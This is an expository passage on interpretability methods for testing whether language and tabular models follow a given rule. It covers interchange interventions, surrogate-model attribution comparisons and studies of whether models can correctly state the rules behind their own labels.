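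They also looked for rivals directly by reading 200 of the 480 rules that models stated in the in-context tests. Each was either the expected rule or contradicted the examples in the prompt, and none was a different rule that still described the model's labels. This is some evidence that rivals are uncommon, although it could only reveal rivals that a model could state.

The argument from training is much weaker against rival rules that people would find natural. Training on a great deal of English may well make a model more likely to treat "LIZARD" as the same word as "lizard", or to group geckos with lizards, than to follow the exact rule. A researcher therefore has to test for these rivals with inputs that contain "LIZARD" and "gecko".

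## Whether the model uses the rule that fits

Two systems can agree with a rule on every input and still work differently inside. In an earlier example, changing one internal state showed that only one of two such systems followed the rule's steps. Researchers run similar tests on trained networks, and they can also ask a language model to state the rule behind its labels.

### Copying a state from one input to another

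An interchange intervention sets a trained network's state to "contains a digit" by copying the numbers from a run on another input that contains a digit. Nobody can set this state by hand, because nobody knows in advance which numbers represent it.

Written as steps, the rule "contains the word 'card' and a digit" checks for "card", checks for a digit, and returns True if both checks succeed. Suppose a researcher wants to test a suspicion that one part of the network's state encodes the digit check.

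1. Run the model on a source input, "lamp 8 field horse salt", and record the suspected state. The label is False because "card" is missing.
2. Run the model on a base input, "river card stone green paper". The label is False because there is no digit.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite the suspected state with the recorded one and let the rest of the network run as usual.
4. Make the same swap in the rule. The check for "card" comes from the base input and the digit check from the source, so both succeed and the rule predicts True.

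If the network's label changes to True, that is good evidence for the suspected role. Neither input gets True on its own, so the swap can't simply have copied the source's label.

One pair of inputs isn't enough, so the table adds three more invented pairs. It also shows what would happen if the copied state had no effect on the label, or if it held the final label instead of the digit check.

| Base input | Source input | Rule predicts | State has no effect | State holds final label |
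| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| river card stone green paper | lamp 8 field horse salt | True | False | False |
| river card 2 green paper | lamp cloud field horse salt | False | True | False |
| lamp cloud field horse salt | river card 2 green paper | False | False | True |
| river card 2 green paper | lamp 8 field horse salt | True | True | False |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the model's label is the one the rule predicts:

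IIA = (1/N) × (number of the N swaps where the two labels match).

If a state encodes the digit check and the network uses it as the rule does, the state scores 100% on these four pairs. A state with no effect scores 50%, and a state that encodes the final label scores 25%.

Interchange intervention accuracy, like agreement, needs a baseline. Suppose "card" and a digit each appear in half of the inputs, independently, and the researcher pairs inputs at random. A state with no effect then scores 75%, because only the quarter of pairs where the base input contains "card" and exactly one of the two inputs contains a digit can reveal that it has no effect. A state that holds the final label also scores 75%. An accuracy of 80% would therefore be weak evidence that the model uses the rule.

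The researcher also has to find the state. Huang and colleagues use a method called distributed alignment search, which looks for a few directions in the vector that the network computes for a token at some layer. If P is the projection onto those directions, the swap replaces the base input's vector with

h_new = (h_base − P·h_base) + P·h_source.

The swaps leave everything outside the chosen directions unchanged. The method adjusts the directions until the labels after the swaps match the rule's predictions as often as possible. Because this fits the directions to the rule, accuracy should be measured on pairs of inputs that weren't used to find them.

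### Predicting when a model will be right

Huang and colleagues tested whether such internal variables help predict correct answers, mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that is small by current standards. One of their tasks has the same form as the rule about "card" and a digit. The prompt asks whether an item costs between two given amounts, and the answer is yes if the price is above the lower amount and below the upper one.

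Their best method starts with familiar inputs that the model answered correctly. It runs the model on the new input, copies the state that encodes a key variable into the runs on several familiar inputs, and measures how often the results match what the rule implies. If the copied state has its usual effect, the method predicts that the model's answer to the new input is correct.

The usual alternative is the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. The researchers scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random correctly answered input above a random wrongly answered one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The table shows the highest of several confidence scores beside the score for copied states.

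| Task and change to the inputs | Confidence, familiar | Confidence, changed | Copied state, familiar | Copied state, changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price range, different currency | 0.804 | 0.631 | 0.907 | 0.856 |
| Choosing a name to complete a sentence, names in another language | 0.935 | 0.767 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text added | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.785 | 0.810 |
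| Following an instruction, prompt reworded | 0.682 | 0.739 | 0.919 | 0.772 |

Copied states did best on 8 of the 10 out-of-distribution tests. Their lead was large on the first two tasks, where researchers know the steps of a solution, but only 0.03 to 0.04 on the last two. Huang and colleagues think the method gains little on the exam because the questions range from law to algebra and share little beyond their format, so the high-level description is very incomplete. Most real text classifiers probably resemble the exam more than the price task in this respect.

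Other internal signals were less robust to changes in the input. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict correctness from the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. On the price task, it scored 0.955 with familiar inputs and 0.627 with a different currency. A similar classifier that used the state identified as the rule's variable fell from 0.955 to 0.693. On this task, training a classifier on the variable's state worked much less well than copying that state and observing the result.

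These tests predict whether an answer is correct. This is the same as predicting agreement with the rule only when the rule defines the correct answer, as in the price task. Huang and colleagues also chose changes that clearly lowered the model's accuracy, so the results may not apply to milder changes.

### Four tests for a faithful rule

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* combines agreement and intervention in one standard. It covers tabular models rather than language models, but they classify the rows of a table after receiving other rows with labels, much as a prompted language model classifies a text after seeing labelled examples. Besides the limits on kappa and accuracy described earlier, the preprint requires a correlation of at least 0.85 between the rule's probabilities and the model's, on average over 49 datasets. Fourth, the rule must still hold under an intervention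 that preserves only the parts of the network specified in the rule.

For a model called TabPFNv2, the rule is a weighted vote. When the network processes a new row, one late layer assigns attention to each labelled row. The rule adds up the attention for each label and picks the label with the highest total, which reproduces the model's prediction on most datasets. For TabICLv2, the rule averages the network's vectors for the rows with each label, then gives a new row the label whose average is closest to its own vector.

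The counts given earlier, 40 of the 49 datasets for TabPFNv2's rule and 43 for TabICLv2's, combine all four tests, so they don't show how often a rule passed the other three but failed the intervention. The preprint describes the opposite case for a third model, Mitra. Interventions confirmed that the attention used in the vote was essential, but the vote was 4.5 points less accurate than the model, outside the 3-point limit. The rule therefore identified an important part of Mitra's mechanism but was too inaccurate to describe the whole classifier.

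The preprint doesn't apply the limit entirely consistently. It reports that only Mitra's rule misses the standard, but across all 49 datasets the vote is 5.0 points less accurate than TabPFNv2, a larger gap than Mitra's. The nine datasets on which TabPFNv2's rule failed may account for most of TabPFNv2's gap.

The best-known intervention here also shows less than the fourth test requires. When the researchers made TabPFNv2 spread its attention evenly over all the labelled rows at the late layer, its accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, no better than always guessing the most common class. The drop shows that the model's accuracy depends on the attention pattern, but not that the pattern is enough to produce the predictions. The researchers acknowledge that later parts of the network may contribute when there are many classes.

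### When several accounts survive

An interchange intervention, like agreement, can fail to distinguish rival rules when the rules agree on all the inputs used. Suppose every digit in the test inputs is a single character and every other word is longer. A state that encodes "contains a one-character word" would then pass every swap designed for "contains a digit". To distinguish the two, the researcher needs a source input such as "lamp x field horse salt", which has a one-character word but no digit.

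TabICLv2, for example, is 86.4% accurate on average, and three simple rules applied to its internal vectors score almost as well. Choosing the class with the nearest average scores 85.4%, a vote among the five nearest labelled rows scores 85.6%, and a fitted linear formula scores 85.9%. Damaging those vectors would make all three rules less accurate, so it couldn't show which of them best describes the model's last step.

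A search for the right state can also find more than one. Huang and colleagues found that states with higher interchange intervention accuracy were generally better at predicting correct answers, but this relationship disappeared as that accuracy approached 100%. Some states in early layers strongly affected the label but were poor at predicting correctness on out-of-distribution inputs. The researchers suggest that the network computes these states easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

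Interventions can still eliminate some accounts that agreement cannot. The first swap in the table distinguishes a state that encodes the digit check from one that holds the final label, which no comparison of ordinary labels would do. Huang and colleagues propose choosing among the remaining accounts by how well they predict the model's behavior.

The tabular study uses predictions in a similar way. If TabPFNv2 behaves like a weighted vote, then changing the labels of the rows that get the most attention should hurt its performance unusually badly. If TabICLv2 relies on distances to class averages, then distorting those distances should hurt its performance. The researchers built inputs to test these predictions and found the expected failures. They describe the rules as summaries of input-output behavior, not claims about internal computation, although the fourth test might suggest a stronger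 claim.

I find this reply mostly convincing, but the behavioral view is still partly right, because when interventions leave several possible accounts, we choose between them by checking which one predicts the model's labels on new inputs.

### Matching answers and matching reasons

Internal measurements without an intervention are weaker evidence. The preprint *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) examines whether researchers can explain a closed language model by studying an open one in its place. It compares pairs of language models, not a rule with a model, but the comparison bears on what agreement shows in either case.

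Their main dataset, BoolQ, contains passages with yes-or-no questions. For each of 11 models, they measured how strongly it favored one answer over the other, as the difference between the two answers' log probabilities. Then they deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change in this value as the sentence's attribution. They measured the match between two models by r², the share of the variation in one model's values that a linear formula based on the other's values explains.

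| Quantity compared | Median r² |
| --- | --- |
| Answers, all pairs | 0.718 |
| Sentence attributions, all pairs | 0.451 |
| Attention patterns, open models | 0.904 |
| Size of internal change after a deletion, open models | 0.843 |
| Alignment of that change with the answer, open models | 0.201 |

Models that gave similar answers often depended on different sentences. Deleting single words instead of sentences widened the gap between the models' agreement on answers (r² of 0.719) and their agreement on attributions (r² of 0.168). The models' attention also fell on nearly the same parts of the text, but one model's attention explained almost none of the variation in another's attributions (a median r² of about 0.002). Chlenski and colleagues conclude that neither matching predictions nor matching mechanisms guarantees matching attributions.

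Part of the high agreement on answers arises because both models answer correctly. Among questions whose correct answer is yes, the r² falls to 0.498 for answers and 0.428 for attributions. Where the correct answer is no, attributions match slightly better than answers, at 0.429 against 0.407. When the questions are further limited to those both models get right, attributions match clearly better, with an r² of more than 0.5 against about 0.2 for answers. This last comparison is hard to interpret, because selecting those questions leaves less variation in the models' answers. Shared correctness also accounted for much of the agreement between J-Miner's scorecards and the classifiers.

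A surrogate can also be much better for some inputs than for others. Chlenski and colleagues used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence most influenced GPT-4o. When one sentence strongly supported Qwen's own answer, Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance. For the other two-thirds of the prompts, it did so 47% of the time.

Attributions don't reveal a mechanism either. Deleting a sentence changes the input, so matching attributions show agreement on altered inputs, measured more finely than with yes-or-no labels. Deletion can also test a rule. If the rule is "contains 'card' and a digit", deleting the only digit from a True input should change the label, but deleting "river" should not. J-Miner's deletion tests used a scorecard to make predictions of this kind.

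### Grading the rule a model states

A researcher can ask a language model to state the rule it uses, then check its answer against a known rule that closely matches its labels.

Sherburn and colleagues call the model's statement of its rule an articulation. They tested articulation with two kinds of prompt, both of which show labelled examples from a classification problem. In one, the model is given two rules, such as "contains the word 'lizard'" and "starts with the word 'lizard'", and chooses the one that fits the examples. In the other, the model has to write the rule itself. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each model's top three rule functions.

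| Model | Chooses the right rule | States the right rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 71.88 |
| GPT-3 (davinci) | 44.79 | 7.29 |
| Curie | 43.75 | 1.04 |
| Babbage | 51.04 | 0 |
| Ada | 51.04 | 0 |

Guessing would get 50% of the choices right, and only GPT-4 did better. The other four models couldn't recognize rules that matched more than 90% of their own in-distribution labels.

GPT-4's average of 71.88% probably combines perfect scores on two rule functions with a low score on the third. The average corresponds to 69 correct statements out of 96, and the published error value is 2.17. If each function had 32 problems, only a split of 32, 32 and 5 gives that error value. GPT-4 would then have stated the third function correctly only 16% of the time. By the same reasoning, all seven of GPT-3's correct statements came from one function. These splits are inferred from the printed numbers,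 but if they are right, the paper's summary that GPT-4 fails on around 30% of rules is misleading, because all of its failures were on one function.

The answer key is also imprecise. "The input contains the word 'card'" is a correct answer in plain English, but it doesn't specify whether "CARD" counts. A model that ignores case and a model that requires an exact match could both give this answer and get full marks, so the grade doesn't show which of the two rules a model follows.

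Sherburn and colleagues also reviewed hundreds of statements from finetuned models, looking for stated rules that differed from the expected one but still fitted the model's labels, and again found none. They say the 200 in-context statements they read included all 120 from GPT-3 and GPT-4. However, 96 for each model would make 192, so they may have read fewer of these than it appears.

### Training GPT-3 to state its rules

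The finetuned GPT-3-c is a clearer test because it closely matched all ten of its rule functions, even on altered inputs. None of its 200 attempts to state these rules was correct.

GPT-3-c did only a little better when choosing between two rules, scoring above 50% for six of the ten functions. It scored just 16.5% for "does not contain W" and 8.3% for "does not start with W". Random guessing would score about 50%, so GPT-3-c must have been choosing the wrong option systematically. Sherburn and colleagues warn that a model may pick whichever option most resembles the inputs. Doing so could produce both high and low scores even if the model couldn't identify the rule.

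They then finetuned GPT-3-c on 500 examples of correct answers and tested it only on rule functions left out of the training. On the choice between two rules, this raised the number of functions on which it scored above 50% from six to nine, with four above 90%. Its score fell on one function, "contains W and W' in sorted order", from 81.1% to 49.6%.

Training it to write the rule helped much less:

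| Rule function | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contains W and W' in sorted order | 0% | 40% |
| Contains W and a digit | 0% | 15% |
| Contains W | 0% | 5% |
| The other seven | 0% | 0% |

The 5% score, one accepted answer in 20, could be a grading error, because GPT-4 graded these statements and was right about 95% of the time on 78 statements that people had also graded. More varied wording in the training examples raised the score for "contains W" from 5% to 15% on 20 problems, which isn't a significant change. Adding written-out reasoning made no difference.

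The trained model often gave a wrong rule that included the right word. For "contains the word 'bat' at least 3 times", it wrote that the input repeats "bat" and contains "bat", which gives a different label from the correct rule only when "bat" appears exactly twice. For "ends with 'sharp'", it wrote that the input contains "sharp" and a noun. This is much further from the correct rule, but grading each statement as right or wrong counts the two errors the same.

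Sherburn and colleagues suggest one explanation that they didn't test. Finetuning GPT-3 to classify might simply add a linear classifier that turns the model's final internal state into a label, and the model would have no way to describe this addition. This could explain some of the failures but not all of them, because GPT-3 also failed when it was prompted without finetuning. They also note that the training covered only ten kinds of rule. GPT-4's further training to follow instructions may have helped it, though finetuning GPT-3 on instructions to state rules didn't help much.

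### Testing a stated rule against the model's own labels

Even if a model's stated rule doesn't match an answer key, a researcher can turn it into a program, apply it to new inputs, and measure its agreement with the model's labels. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, a 2025 preprint, did this with GPT-4. GPT-4 received sets of labelled objects, such as a small blue circle marked True, then stated a rule and labelled the next set. GPT-3.5 drafted code for each rule, and people checked and corrected the code.

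For 34 rules built from "and", "or" and "not", GPT-4's labels matched its stated rules on 96.3% of objects. By the last set of objects, however, it had found a rule equivalent to the true one for only 15 of the 34 (44.1%). When the true rule was "circle and blue", for example, GPT-4 stated "large and blue", which fitted 85% of the labels it had seen.

For harder rules that compare an object with others in the set, such as "same color as another object", none of GPT-4's final statements was equivalent to the true rule. But in a sample of these rules, its labels matched its statements 95.5% of the time. Grading the statements only against the true rule would have missed how well they described GPT-4's labels.

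GPT-4 wrote the rule and the labels in the same reply, with the rule first, so this consistency could have come from applying the rule it had just written. That is a simpler explanation than the researchers' view that the statements and labels come from a common internal representation. Asking for the rule also seems to have changed how GPT-4 classified the objects. Over the last quarter of the objects, accuracy on the easier rules was 98.7% without a stated rule and 93.4% with one, and on the harder rules it was 73.7% and 68.7%. The 96.3% therefore describes GPT-4 when it states a rule first, and may not apply when it only gives labels.

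Models do much worse on a test that avoids this problem by collecting the labels in a separate conversation. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked models how an input would have to differ to change their answer. Suppose a model predicts that a patient has a high risk of heart disease. Its answer might be that it would have predicted a low risk if the patient's blood pressure had been 110. The researchers can then submit the changed case in a new conversation and see whether the prediction changes.

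They also measured whether the change was larger than necessary. If 125 would have been enough, an answer of 110 is true but uninformative. To find the smallest change that worked, they used tables of data with few enough possible inputs that they could get the model's prediction for each one.

Mayne and colleagues asked models for any change to an input that would alter their prediction. The models usually gave one that worked but was far larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest such change, they usually made it too small to have any effect. This pattern held across several models and datasets. Either kind of answer would mislead a doctor who wanted to know at what point the model's prediction changes.

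These results show that a model can give a plausible account of its own decisions without being able to predict them accurately. They don't contradict GPT-4's success on two rule functions, because these tasks require a boundary between numbers, whereas ArticulateRules mostly requires words.

### Why a correct statement isn't proof of use

Even a model that always states the right rule might not be using it. Sherburn and colleagues treat a correct statement as necessary for a faithful self-explanation but not sufficient. The prompt that asks for the rule contains dozens of examples labelled by the true rule, not by the model, so a person who had never seen the model could work out the rule from them. The model could do the same when asked to state the rule, and still label new inputs some other way, such as by looking up the most similar examples.

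One way to make this alternative less likely is to give the same examples to a second model. If its description of the rule is as accurate as the first model's, then the first model's success required no special information about its own workings.

Another approach is to choose cases where the examples and the model's labels point to different rules. In tests by Si and colleagues, text-davinci-002 often followed the intended feature of a sentence pair even though half of its examples contradicted that feature. If such a model named the feature it followed, that answer would be harder to explain as a simple reading of the examples.

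Sherburn and colleagues suggest that future work also look inside the model. If the parts of the network that matter when the model classifies also matter when it states the rule, that would be evidence of a real connection between the two.

Failure to state a rule doesn't show that the model isn't using it, either. People can learn to follow patterns that they can't put into words, and GPT-3-c may have done the same with "contains W and a digit". Its classifications matched that rule on 96.7% of altered inputs, but it never stated the rule before the extra training. An interchange intervention on the digit check could have helped show whether the model used the rule, but it would have required access to GPT-3's internal states, which OpenAI didn't provide.
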